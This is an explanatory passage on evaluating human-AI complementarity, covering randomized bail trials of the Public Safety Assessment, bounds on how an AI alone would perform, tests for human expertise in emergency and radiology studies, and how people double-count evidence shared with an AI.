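$$L_{\text{assisted}} - L_{\text{unaided}} = (FN_1 - FN_0) - \ell\,(TN_1 - TN_0)$$

Everything on the right concerns released defendants, whose outcomes the court knows. Statisticians call the difference *identified*, meaning anyone can calculate it from the data and the stated assumptions.

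Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases in each group:

| | Unaided judges | Assisted judges | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released and reoffended | 140 | 50 | −90 |
| Released and did not reoffend | 560 | 350 | −210 |
| Detained | 300 | 600 | +300 |
| Accuracy among the released | 80% | 87.5% | +7.5 points |

Per 1,000 cases, the assisted judges made 90 fewer false negatives. But they also released 210 fewer people who would have stayed out of trouble, so they must have detained 210 more of them. Their error rate was therefore 12 percentage points higher. An evaluator who looked only at released defendants would count only the false negatives and conclude that the AI had helped.

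Neither error rate is known, because both depend on how many of the 1,000 defendants would reoffend if judges released everyone. But the assisted judges' rate is 12 percentage points higher whatever that number is. The unaided group's results put the number between 140 and 440. If it is 140, unaided judges are wrong in 44% of cases and assisted judges in 56%. If it is 440, the figures are 14% and 26%.

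Each case scores 1 if the judge released a defendant who reoffended, $-\ell$ if the judge released one who did not, and 0 if the judge detained the defendant. The difference between the two groups' average scores is the difference in loss. With $\ell = 1$, the averages here are −0.42 and −0.30, a difference of 0.12 with a 95% interval of about 0.06 to 0.18.

Whether the advice helps also depends on how bad each error is. In the example, the difference in loss is $-0.09 + 0.21\,\ell$, which is zero when $\ell$ is 3/7. The advice therefore improves decisions if we consider a missed reoffender more than about 2.3 times as bad as a needless detention, and worsens them if we consider it less bad than that. Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest repeating the significance test for many values of $\ell$ and reporting for which values the assisted judges are clearly better, for which they are clearly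 worse and for which the result is inconclusive.

### The range for the AI alone

Complementarity also requires assisted judges to beat the AI alone, but no group in this experiment has its cases decided by the AI alone. The evaluator can run the AI on every case to see what it would have decided. But when the AI would have released someone the judge detained, nobody knows whether that person would have reoffended.

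Suppose that in each group of 1,000, the AI recommends releasing 400 defendants. The judges dealt with those 400 as follows:

| | Unaided judges | Assisted judges |
|---|---|---|
| Released and reoffended | 30 | 35 |
| Released and did not reoffend | 300 | 325 |
| Detained | 70 | 40 |

The results from the unaided group show that between 30 and 100 of the 400 would reoffend if released. Those from the assisted group put the number between 35 and 75. The true number must lie in both ranges, as with the lenient and strict judges earlier, so it is between 35 and 75.

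The assisted judges released 400 people, of whom 50 reoffended. The AI alone would also release 400, so it would do better than the assisted judges only if fewer than 50 of them reoffended. The number could be above or below 50. When the two errors count equally, the AI's error rate is between 3 percentage points lower and 5 percentage points higher than the assisted judges'.

If a needless detention counts a fifth as much as a missed reoffender, the assisted judges have a clearly smaller loss than the unaided judges. Whether they show complementarity then depends entirely on those 40 detained defendants.

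The range for the difference can be no wider than

$$(1 + \ell) \times P(\text{the AI would release and the judge detains})$$

The evaluator can use whichever group gives the smaller probability, and combining the two groups sometimes gives an even narrower range. In the example, the range is 2 × 4%, or 8 points, wide. Disagreements in the other direction add nothing to the width, because the court knows their outcomes. A strict AI is therefore easier to evaluate than a lenient one. Ben-Michael and colleagues also point out that calculating the limits separately for different kinds of case and then averaging them can narrow the range, although it makes estimation harder.

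To claim complementarity, the evaluator has to show that assisted judges beat unaided judges and would also beat the AI even if the missing outcomes were as favourable to the AI as possible. A complementary combination can fail the second condition just because judges often detain people whom the AI would release.

### The bail trial in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the framework to their own trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At an arrestee's first hearing, the judge chooses between a *signature bond*, which requires no payment, and *cash bail*, which the arrestee must deposit to go free. The tool was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a simple points system that uses age and criminal history to score the risk that someone will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula turns these scores into a recommendation. The PSA is a much older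 style of tool than the language models in other studies of complementarity.

According to an earlier paper on the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), court employees numbered the cases in order of arrival and gave the judge the PSA printout for even-numbered cases. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests.

The judge disagreed with the PSA's recommendation in 30.1% of cases without the printout and 24.5% with it. In both groups, most disagreements were cases where the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond. The judge took some notice of the tool, but set cash bail in about a quarter of cases with or without it.

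The PSA did not significantly change the judge's overall error rate, false negatives or false positives, with a new crime as the outcome. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe these estimates as relatively precise. Counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues presented in April 2025 allow a rough check:

| | Judge alone | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 | 202 |
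| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 | 503 |
| Cash bail | 238 | 243 |

By the formula above, the error rate was 1.7 points lower with the PSA, but the 95% interval runs from 9 points lower to 5.5 points higher. The published analysis adjusts for arrestees' characteristics and counts slightly fewer new crimes, so its interval will differ somewhat. Still, most of the gains in other studies of complementarity would fit inside an interval this wide. Narrowing it to 2 points either side would take about 25,000 cases. The trial therefore did not show that the PSA helps the judge, but it can't rule out a modest benefit.

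#### The PSA without the judge

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that replacing the judge with the PSA alone would have produced significantly more false positives, that is, cash bail for people who would not have committed a new crime if released on a signature bond. The difference in false negatives was generally not significant.

The counts of disagreements show how the trial could settle this without the missing outcomes. In the unaided group, the PSA recommended cash bail for 195 people to whom the judge gave a signature bond, and a signature bond for 89 people for whom the judge set cash bail. The judge therefore made at most 89 false positives that the PSA would have avoided. If more than 89 of the 195 (46%) committed no new crime, the PSA must have more false positives than the judge. Among everyone in the unaided group who got a signature bond, 70% committed no new crime.

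False negatives are harder to compare because they depend on how many of the 89 would have committed a crime. This also makes the total error rate uncertain. With equal weights, the comparison was inconclusive overall, but the PSA alone did significantly worse than the judge for non-white arrestees.

Ben-Michael and colleagues then varied the weight of a false positive from a hundredth to a hundred times that of a false negative. The unaided judge was clearly better than the PSA alone when a false positive counted at least 1.78 times as much as a false negative. Below that ratio, the result was ambiguous, and the PSA alone was never clearly better. Their conclusion that the PSA is less accurate than the judge is therefore too strong for anyone who thinks a new crime is at least as bad as unnecessary cash bail, because the trial doesn't show which is better under those weights.

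The assisted judge made fewer false positives than the PSA alone but was not significantly better than the unaided judge, so the trial does not establish complementarity.

The PSA might still help in some cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues searched for the best rule for when to show it to the judge. The rule they found was to show it only when the arrestee had a warning for violent crime and fairly high scores on the other two risks. This rule cut the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing the PSA. They used the same cases to choose the rule and to estimate its benefit, so even this small estimate is probably too high.

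#### A language model in the judge's place

An evaluator can calculate the limits on an AI's performance even if nobody used that AI in the trial. The evaluator needs only the AI's decision on each case, and can get this years later. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried this with Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024. They described each arrestee to the model using the PSA's inputs, and asked it whether to require cash bail.

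Llama 3 was harsher than the judge and would have produced significantly more false positives, overall and in every subgroup. As with the PSA, the difference in false negatives was generally not significant. This result comes from an early model given a single prompt and a short list of facts, so it is little guide to how a model from late 2026 would do. Because the trial data are public, researchers could rerun the comparison on the same 1,891 cases with a current model, as long as its training data did not include the outcomes.

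### When one case affects the next

The proof assumes that the judge treats each case separately. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this is unlikely when the same judge sees a risk score in only some cases. People like to be consistent, so a judge might ignore a score that is missing half the time, or she might learn what it usually recommends and apply that to cases where she can't see it. Either response would make decisions made with and without the score more alike and hide the effect of the AI.

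In one of their models, a judge follows the recommendations only if she sees them in more than a certain share of cases. If that share is 60% and the trial provides recommendations in half of all cases, she will hardly ever follow them. The trial would then show almost no effect, even though providing them in every case would have a large one. This all-or-nothing version doesn't fit Dane County, where the judge agreed with the PSA more often after seeing it. A weaker version might fit, in which case the trial would understate how much the PSA changes decisions when it is used in every case.

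Raji and Liu describe two other ways the design of an experiment could change how judges respond. A judge with limited time may follow fewer "high risk" warnings if she gets many of them, and a judge who learns about the AI's mistakes may stop trusting it. The effect of the AI then depends on where the researchers set the threshold for a warning and how accurate the AI is on the first few cases.

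Ben-Michael and colleagues used only each arrestee's first case to make the assumption of no interference between cases more credible. This prevents a defendant's earlier case from affecting a later one, but the judge may still be influenced by memories of other people's cases. A better safeguard is to randomise twice, first assigning each judge a share of cases in which to see the recommendation (a quarter, three-quarters or all, for example) and then selecting which cases those are. If the AI's effect is the same whatever the share, interference is probably not a serious problem.

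That design needs many judges, but Raji and Liu report that only one took part in the Dane County trial. Having only one judge also makes it harder to generalise the results to other courts, because another judge could rely on the PSA far more or far less.

### Interim data and first arrests

The 1,891 cases are about 40% of those in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present their results as an illustration of the method rather than the final analysis. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) uses a larger dataset of 4,445 arrestees from the same trial. With that many first arrests, the rough interval above would narrow from about ±7 points to a little under ±5, still too wide to detect a small benefit.

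Using only first arrests excludes the later cases of 968 of the 4,445 arrestees in the larger dataset, 315 of whom had at least three cases. A risk score based on criminal history may be most informative for people who return to court repeatedly, or the judge may already know them well. Leaving out their later cases makes interference less likely, but the results may not hold for the court's full workload.

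### When the advice changes more than the decision

The framework treats each hearing as a choice between two options. In Dane County, the judge could also attach conditions to release, such as monitoring or drug tests, which the analysis leaves out. This omission matters if the PSA affects which conditions the judge sets.

If judges release the same 700 people out of 1,000 with or without the AI, but its warnings lead them to monitor some of those released, the number who reoffend might fall from 140 to 100. The formula would then give 40 fewer false negatives and 40 more true negatives, which in turn implies 40 fewer false positives. The error rate would appear to fall by 8 percentage points, although the judges released the same people and the real benefit was that 40 fewer of them reoffended.

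This breaks the assumption that the recommendation affects outcomes only through the recorded decision. Keeping defendants unaware of the AI's advice is not enough to prevent this. The evaluator should also compare release conditions in the two groups, and either treat different conditions as different decisions or keep the conditions the same throughout the trial.

### What counts as a correct decision

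All of these error rates depend only on what a defendant would do if released, so cash bail counts as correct even for someone who would commit a crime either way. Three of the framework's six authors have since worked on this problem with another colleague. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, divide defendants into four types:

| Type | New crime if released? | New crime if given cash bail? |
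|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

The original framework treats the safe and backlash types alike, and the preventable and hopeless types alike. A court that cares about preventing crime would want to distinguish the types within each pair, since cash bail does some good with the preventable type, none with the hopeless type and harm with the backlash type. But nobody can observe a defendant's type, because that would require seeing what the same person does both when released and when given bail.

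*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) works out which loss functions researchers can still use. The main condition is that the loss is *additive*, meaning it can include one term for what happened and another for what would have happened under the alternative, but no extra term for a particular combination of the two. For example, the loss from setting cash bail could include a fixed amount $c$, plus a "regret" $r$ when the defendant would have committed no crime if released.

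With only two options, the loss with regret ranks judges in the same order as an ordinary loss without regret. If the loss with regret assigns 1 to a crime after release, the equivalent ordinary loss assigns $c + r$ to cash bail and $1 + r$ to a crime after release. The two losses differ by $r$ for every defendant who would commit a crime if released, whatever the judge decides, so the difference cancels out when we compare judges. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* proves that every additive loss has an equivalent ordinary loss when there are two options. With three or more options, regret can change the ranking in ways that no ordinary loss can reproduce.

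Randomising the advice is also enough to compare assisted with unaided judges when there are two options and the loss is additive. The trial shows how the advice changes the number of crimes among people released and, separately, among people given bail. Under an additive loss, the comparison depends only on these two changes and the change in how often judges set bail.

A rule that counts bail as correct only for the preventable type is not additive, because it depends on both outcomes together. It becomes additive if cash bail never causes a crime. The number of preventable cases is then the number of people who would commit a crime if released minus the number who would do so if given bail. But this assumption rules out the backlash type, and it would be false if some people lost their jobs because they were jailed and stole as a result.

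A companion paper, *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026), addresses the more basic worry that it may be irrational to care about what would have happened. It shows that preferences based on such losses are coherent, in that they satisfy a generalised version of the standard axioms for rational choice under uncertainty.

#### The same tool in Utah

Imai and colleagues tried the wider framework on a second trial of the PSA, with 9,855 cases from four counties in Utah. There the judges were harsher than the PSA. They released 18.3% of arrestees without cash bail when they didn't have the PSA and 23.6% when they did.

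This difference would make it very hard to use the earlier method to compare the judges with the PSA alone. Even with the PSA's advice, judges set cash bail against a recommendation to release in 46.1% of all cases, so with equal weights the range for the difference in error rates could be as wide as 92 points. In Dane County, judges did so in 7.4% of cases, which limits the range to about 15 points.

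Imai and colleagues get a single estimate instead by assuming that, among arrestees with the same file, the judge's decision is unrelated to how the arrestee would behave. This is more believable in Utah than in most courts because judges there decide from paper files without a hearing, and the researchers obtained those files, including the police officer's description of the arrest. The assumption could still fail if their statistical model missed something in the text that judges noticed. The method also needs cases where similar files led to different decisions, and these are harder to find the more detail the model takes into account.

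Whether the PSA improved the judges' decisions depended on the losses that the researchers assigned to cash bail, crimes after bail and regret. When the loss for cash bail was high, the judges did better with the PSA, because it made them more lenient. For other combinations, they did better without it or the comparison was ambiguous.

### Adding an AI-alone group

Letting the AI decide a random third of the cases is the simplest way to replace the range for the AI alone with an estimate. The earlier proof then works for any two of the three groups. In the invented example, suppose the AI releases 400 of its 1,000 defendants and 60 of them reoffend. The assisted judges also released 400, of whom 50 reoffended, so they beat the AI. If a needless detention counts a fifth as much as a missed reoffender, they beat the unaided judges as well, and the combination is complementary. Their lead over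 the AI is so small that the evaluator would need several thousand cases per group to distinguish it from chance.

Ben-Michael and colleagues mention the option of randomly assigning some cases to the AI alone, but a court can't do this where the law requires a judge to decide. It is realistic where an organisation may lawfully automate the decision and can correct mistakes cheaply, as with weekly stock orders, or where the AI already decides some cases on its own. In medicine, it would be hard to justify unless doctors were genuinely unsure whether the AI alone was worse.

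An AI-alone group can also make outcomes depend on who made the decision, not only on what was decided. Defendants may not know whether a judge has read a risk score, but they would notice if there were no judge, and they might behave differently because a machine decided their case. A human could announce every decision in the same way, but that would deceive people about who had made it.

A smaller experiment may be enough, because only one kind of disagreement creates the uncertainty. A bank could lend to a random sample of the applicants whom its AI would accept and its loan officers reject, and leave every other decision to its staff. Those applicants' repayments would show how the AI's extra loans turn out. In the bail example, this would mean releasing some of the 40 people whom the AI would release and the assisted judges chose to detain, which few courts would allow.

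## When the human and the AI know different things

Even a well-randomised trial can mislead if the human and the AI have different information. A decision-maker's *information set* is everything they can see or know about a case when they decide. A doctor who examines a patient has a larger information set than a model given only the patient's file. If she makes better diagnoses, the reason may be what she saw and heard rather than better reasoning. A study can also favour the model, for example by barring doctors from examining patients or consulting reference works and giving the doctors and the model the same tidy written summary. If the model then makes better diagnoses, that may be partly because the doctors lost their usual sources and somebody had already picked out the relevant facts.

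### Equal facts and the facts in normal use

To find out who reasons better from the same facts, the evaluator has to give both sides equal information. To find out who makes better decisions at work, each side needs its natural information, meaning the facts it would have in normal use. The answers can differ, as in this invented example:

| Accuracy | File only | File and examination |
|---|---|---|
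| Model alone | 76% | – |
| Doctor alone | 70% | 82% |
| Doctor with the model's advice | 80% | 82% |

The model makes better use of the file, but the doctor makes better decisions once she can examine the patient. A study that gave everyone only the file would also report complementarity, because 80% is higher than both 70% and 76%, but the model's advice would add nothing in a hospital where doctors examine their patients.

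The model may also depend on information that a physician collected. If its input includes notes that a physician wrote after an examination, the "AI alone" still needs that physician, and the comparison covers only the last step of the diagnosis. The study that merged physicians' and models' diagnoses used written cases, so it provides little evidence about how either would do with a patient in the room.

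Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, addressed both questions in one experiment with 227 professional radiologists and the records of 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw a chest X-ray and estimated the probability that the patient had each of several conditions. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the patient's history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), which they normally use, and, separately, whether they saw an AI's predictions. The AI had only the X-ray, so radiologists who didn't see the history had the same facts about the patient as the AI.

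Seeing the history reduced the average error of the radiologists' estimates by 4%, or only about 0.01 on a probability scale from 0 to 1. The AI therefore lacked useful facts, but it was still more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

The answers treated as correct came from five specialists who saw both the X-ray and the patient's history, which Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge makes the test harder for the AI. This also complicates the comparison between the AI and radiologists who saw only the X-ray, because the specialists' answers reflect information that neither had. It may exaggerate the value of the history too, because a radiologist who interprets the history as the specialists do will move closer to their answer, whether or not that answer is right.

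### Why a less accurate human can still help

Radiologists may still have something to contribute when an AI outperforms most of them, because average accuracy doesn't show whether they can correct some of its errors. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a doctor is right on 60. In 10 of the AI's 20 errors, the patient mentions a drug that is missing from the file, and the doctor realises that it changes the diagnosis. She repeats the AI's other 10 errors. If she overrules the AI only when a patient mentions the drug, they get 90 cases right. If she overrules it whenever she disagrees, they get only 60, because the final answer is always hers.

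The cue doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. If patients also mentioned the drug in 4 cases where the AI was right, overruling the AI whenever the drug was mentioned would correct 10 errors and introduce 4, for a score of 86. With yes-or-no decisions, overruling the AI on this cue helps as long as the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where the cue appears.

The oracle score in this example is also 90, but a real rule can reach it here because the doctor can notice the cue before anyone knows the correct diagnosis.

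### Testing for information outside the record

An evaluator usually has no record of such cues, but can test whether people's decisions reflect them. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test that checks whether experts can distinguish between cases that look identical in the data. Write $X$ for the recorded features of a case, $\hat{Y}$ for the expert's forecast and $Y$ for the outcome. If the expert knows nothing useful beyond $X$, then

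$$Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X$$

This means that, among cases with the same recorded features, the expert's forecasts are unrelated to the outcomes. The test works as follows:

1. Pair cases whose recorded features are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. Calculate the expert's loss on these cases.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the expert's two forecasts but leave the outcomes where they are. Then recalculate the loss.
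4. Repeat step 3 many times, for example 1,000.
5. Count how often the swapped forecasts do better than the real ones, settling ties at random. This share is roughly the *p*-value. If it is very small, the expert was probably using information that the recorded features lack.

The unrecorded facts that bias outcome data when decisions hide the outcome are exactly what this test looks for.

#### The emergency-room study

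Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. Physicians had to decide whether to admit each patient. A standard tool for this decision, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, converts nine characteristics, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin, into points. The researchers counted admission as correct if the patient had a bad outcome, which meant needing urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, dying within 30 days, or returning within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% did.

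| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Patients with a bad outcome whom the rule admits | Other patients whom the rule sends home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone with a score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone with a score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The last rule is by far the most accurate, but it would send home 27% of the patients who go on to have a bad outcome, which few hospitals would want. The cautious threshold of 1 is also more accurate than the physicians, and it misses only slightly more of these patients than they do.

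Nevertheless, the test gave strong evidence that the physicians were using information beyond the nine characteristics. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical characteristics. Only 44 could affect the result, because in the rest the physicians made the same decision for both patients or both patients had the same outcome. In 42 of the 44, the physicians admitted the patient with the bad outcome and sent the other one home, and in the other 2 they did the reverse. Without extra information, the physicians would have been equally likely to do either in each pair, and a split this uneven would almost never happen (*p* < 0.001). With only 100 pairs, the split was 5 to 1 and the *p*-value was 0.061.

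The result holds however the evaluator weights the two kinds of error, because swapping the decisions in a correctly sorted pair always increases the loss by adding one missed patient and one needless admission.

A less reassuring explanation is that admission itself can produce a "bad outcome", because patients have to be in hospital to receive the urgent treatment that counts as one. If two patients are equally ill and a physician admits one of them at random, the admitted patient is more likely to have such treatment on record, and the physician will seem to have chosen well. The study reduces this problem because a different specialist usually decided on the treatment, and because the researchers counted patients who went home and came back. But Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not account for decisions that affect the outcome.

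The test also shows only that physicians add something beyond these nine characteristics. For example, they may have asked whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make bleeding worse but don't count towards the score. A model that read the physicians' notes might have this information too. To find out whether people add anything to a particular AI, an evaluator can use that AI's prediction as $X$ and pair cases with the same prediction.

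### Cases that algorithms cannot tell apart

Matching on recorded features works poorly for images, because no two X-rays are identical. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, instead look for groups of cases that a chosen set of algorithms can't tell apart. A group $S$ qualifies if every algorithm $f$ in the set satisfies

$$|\text{Cov}(f(X),\, Y \mid X \in S)| \leq \alpha$$

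The covariance on the left measures how much an algorithm's predictions rise and fall with the outcomes within the group, and $\alpha$ is a small tolerance. If the covariance is close to zero for every algorithm, none of them helps much to identify which patients in the group are ill.

The method sorts all the cases into such groups and then checks whether people's forecasts track the outcomes within each one. If they do, it fits a simple formula that predicts the outcome from the human forecast. If they don't, it predicts the group's average outcome for everyone. Alur and colleagues prove that the mean squared error within a group is then lower than that of any algorithm in the set by at least

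$$4\,\text{Cov}(Y, \hat{Y} \mid X \in S)^2 - 2\alpha$$

They tried this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight leading algorithms from a public competition and three radiologists. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms were about equally good. But for 148 of the patients, all eight algorithms predicted a collapse, so their predictions could not separate the patients who had one from those who didn't. The published error rates imply these counts:

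| | Collapses detected, out of 106 | Patients correctly cleared, out of 42 | Total correct, out of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

The radiologists could partly tell these patients apart, which the algorithms could not do at all. But simply using a radiologist's answers for this group would add at most one correct diagnosis, and using the second radiologist's would lose nine.

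The radiologists' answers are more useful for estimating probabilities. Among all 148 patients, 72% had a collapsed lung. The figure was 79% when the first radiologist reported a collapse and 49% otherwise. Using these two probabilities instead of 72% for everyone would cut the mean squared error from 0.203 to 0.187. The separate probabilities could help a doctor choose whom to examine further, even though using them hardly changes the number of correct yes-or-no answers.

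The radiologists in this study saw only the X-ray, so they had no information that the AI lacked. Their contribution must have come from reading the same image differently. However, a panel of five other radiologists set the reference answers, and this may have favoured the human readers.

### What the extra information is worth

The emergency-room test can detect extra information but can't say how much better it would make decisions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure this potential gain. Let $D$ be the decisions that someone already makes and $V$ the new information. The value of $V$ is

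$$R(D \text{ and } V) - R(D)$$

where $R$ is the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how the available information relates to the outcome. To estimate it, an evaluator can take these steps:

1. Fit a model that predicts the outcome from $D$ alone, and another that predicts it from $D$ and $V$ together.
2. For each case, find the decision with the highest expected payoff according to each model.
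3. Score both sets of decisions against the real outcomes and take the average difference.

As with merging rules, the evaluator should do the scoring on new cases, not those used to fit the models.

In the example of the unrecorded drug, suppose each correct decision scores 1. An ideal decision-maker would average 0.80 with the AI's answers alone and 0.90 with the cue as well, so the cue is worth 0.10. Now suppose the evaluator had recorded only the doctor's yes-or-no answers. She and the AI disagree in 40 cases, and the AI is right in 30 of them. If nothing else in the record helps show which disagreements she gets right, the best rule is always to follow the AI, so her answers add nothing to the AI's. To avoid missing information like the cue, an evaluator should record people's reasons and confidence as well as their decisions.

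Two sources of information can also be useful only when combined. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people, and their errors are independent. If only one source is available, a patient it flags has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both sources flag the patient, the chance is 83.1%. A hospital that treats only patients who are more likely than not to be ill would therefore never treat someone based on one source alone, but would treat a patient flagged by both.

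#### Potential and actual gains

Guo and colleagues tested their measure in an online experiment with 421 people. Each person estimated the prices of 12 houses, then revised the estimates after seeing an AI's predictions. They had six facts about each house, but the researchers made two of them hard to interpret by labelling them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changing their scales. One AI used all six facts, while another used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first AI's inputs so that the two would be about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%.

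| | AI with all six facts | AI with the four clear facts |
|---|---|---|
| Potential reduction in error, beyond the best use of people's guesses | 4.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Actual reduction, averaged over all displays | 6.2 points | 6.0 points |
| Actual reduction when the display highlighted the AI's extra information | 6.9 points | 5.3 points |

The first AI had more than twice the second's potential for improvement, but the actual improvements were almost the same. The difference in improvement was larger when the display highlighted the facts that gave the AI information missing from people's guesses. This suggests that people make better use of an AI's extra information when they know where it comes from.

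The actual reductions exceed the potential ones because they start from a different baseline. The potential reductions start after an ideal decision-maker has corrected any regular bias in people's guesses, such as a tendency to guess too high. The actual reductions start from the raw guesses, so an AI could produce some of them just by correcting that bias. They also measure improvement only over people's own earlier guesses, so they are not evidence of complementarity.

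People who use an AI at work often don't know what information it receives. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) describes interviews with staff who screen calls about child welfare. They were unsure what information the model received and wanted help understanding how it complemented their own.

Guo and colleagues also found a large gap between potential and actual gains in data from an earlier experiment on detecting deepfake videos. They calculated that the AI's predictions contained about 65% of all the available information, people's unaided decisions about 15%, and the decisions of people who had seen the AI's predictions about 30%. Seeing the AI's predictions doubled the information in people's decisions, but most of what the AI could have contributed was still lost.

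### Counting the same evidence twice

People can lose information by mistaking shared evidence for independent confirmation. If a radiologist and an AI both diagnose a disease from the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had relied on a separate sign. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* works out how much harm this mistake can do.

In its main model, the human and the AI each draw on some of the clues in a common pool. The *overlap*, $\lambda$, is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. The *precision* of a source is 1 divided by the variance of its errors, so a more accurate source has a higher precision. Let $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ be the precisions of the human and the AI, and $\tau_0$ the precision of what was known before either looked at the case. A person who treats the AI's evidence as independent of her own then has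 a mean squared error of

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{2\lambda\,\tau_A}{T}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the sum of the three precisions. If no clues overlapped, her error would be $1/T$, and the factor in brackets shows how much overlap increases it. If all three precisions are 1, the formulas give these errors:

| Overlap | Human alone | AI alone | Assisted human who double-counts | Assisted human who allows for overlap |
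|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 85% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

At 85% overlap, someone who double-counts does worse with the AI than without it, while someone who allows for the overlap still beats both baselines. For people who double-count, complementarity is possible only if

$$\lambda < \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\tau_H}{2(\tau_0 + \tau_H)}$$

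which is 75% in this example. Below 50%, even a weak AI improves their decisions. Between 50% and 75%, the AI's accuracy has to lie between the two thresholds mentioned earlier. At 60% overlap, for example, its precision must be between 0.4 and about 1.2 times the human's.

High overlap therefore rules out complementarity only for people who make this mistake. A person who combined the evidence perfectly would gain from any AI that provided new information, however accurate the AI became. The exact thresholds depend on assuming bell-shaped errors and a simple pool of clues. The paper leaves measuring overlap in real workplaces to future work.

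#### Why the radiologists did not benefit from the AI

The radiology experiment suggests that experts make this mistake. When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve significantly. The predictions improved their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but made them worse when it was uncertain.

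To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted several models of how the radiologists combined the evidence. The models use *log-odds*, the logarithm of the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. In the best-fitting model,

$$\text{final log-odds} = 0.88 \times \text{own log-odds} + 0.26 \times \text{evidence from the AI}$$

Someone who combined the evidence correctly would give both terms a weight of 1, after removing anything they had already considered from the AI's evidence. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of that weight, and they treated it as independent of their own even though both had read the same X-ray. When the AI put the probability of a condition between 20% and 60%, the radiologists tended to raise their estimates, although the correct calculation would have lowered them on average.

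Complementarity was still possible. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.85. A formula that merged its predictions with the radiologists' unaided estimates scored 0.88, which was better than 86% of the radiologists. The gain may be slightly overstated if the researchers tested the formula on the data they used to fit it.

#### When nobody knows how good the AI is

Even someone who understands overlap may not know how much to trust the AI on a new task. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person can be sure of benefiting from an AI whose quality is uncertain. Let $\delta$ be the lowest covariance between the AI's prediction and the truth that the person considers possible, and $\gamma$ the highest possible covariance between the AI's errors and her own. In their basic model, she can guarantee an improvement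 over her own best forecast only if

$$\gamma < \delta \times (\text{share of the variance in her forecasts that is error})$$

This always holds if the AI is at least somewhat informative and its errors are unrelated or opposite to the human's. The more their errors coincide, the better the AI or the worse the human has to be for this to hold.

Byun and Wilder found that people and OpenAI's GPT-5 models tended to make the same errors. The correlation between their errors was 0.96 on a benchmark of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions about the results of 43 social science experiments. Asking the model to argue against the usual view lowered the correlation on the social science predictions to −0.34. But this was the only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task that produced a negative correlation, and combining the forecasts reduced the mean squared error only slightly, from 0.0052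 for people alone to 0.0049.

This obstacle arises because the person doesn't know how good the AI is, so data on past cases can reduce it. If she knows exactly how her forecasts, the AI's forecasts and the truth are related, she can benefit from any new information in the AI's forecasts, even when her errors and the AI's are positively correlated.

### From potential to a working combination

Agarwal and colleagues used their results to design a system that assigns each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the AI's help. For one common finding, cloudy areas in the lungs, they calculated that if missing a diagnosis is very harmful, radiologists should see about half of the cases, most of them without the AI's predictions. A hospital could therefore benefit from using both radiologists and AI without showing either one's answers to the other.

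This too is only a potential gain, because the researchers calculated it from separate readings without running the system. They warn that such a system could change what radiologists expect of the cases they receive, or lead them to respond strategically. A radiologist who knows that the AI has already taken the easy cases might look harder for disease in the rest, or report it too often. To confirm the gain, the hospital would have to run the whole system on new cases, with the information everyone would normally have, and compare its decisions with those of the radiologists alone and the AI alone.
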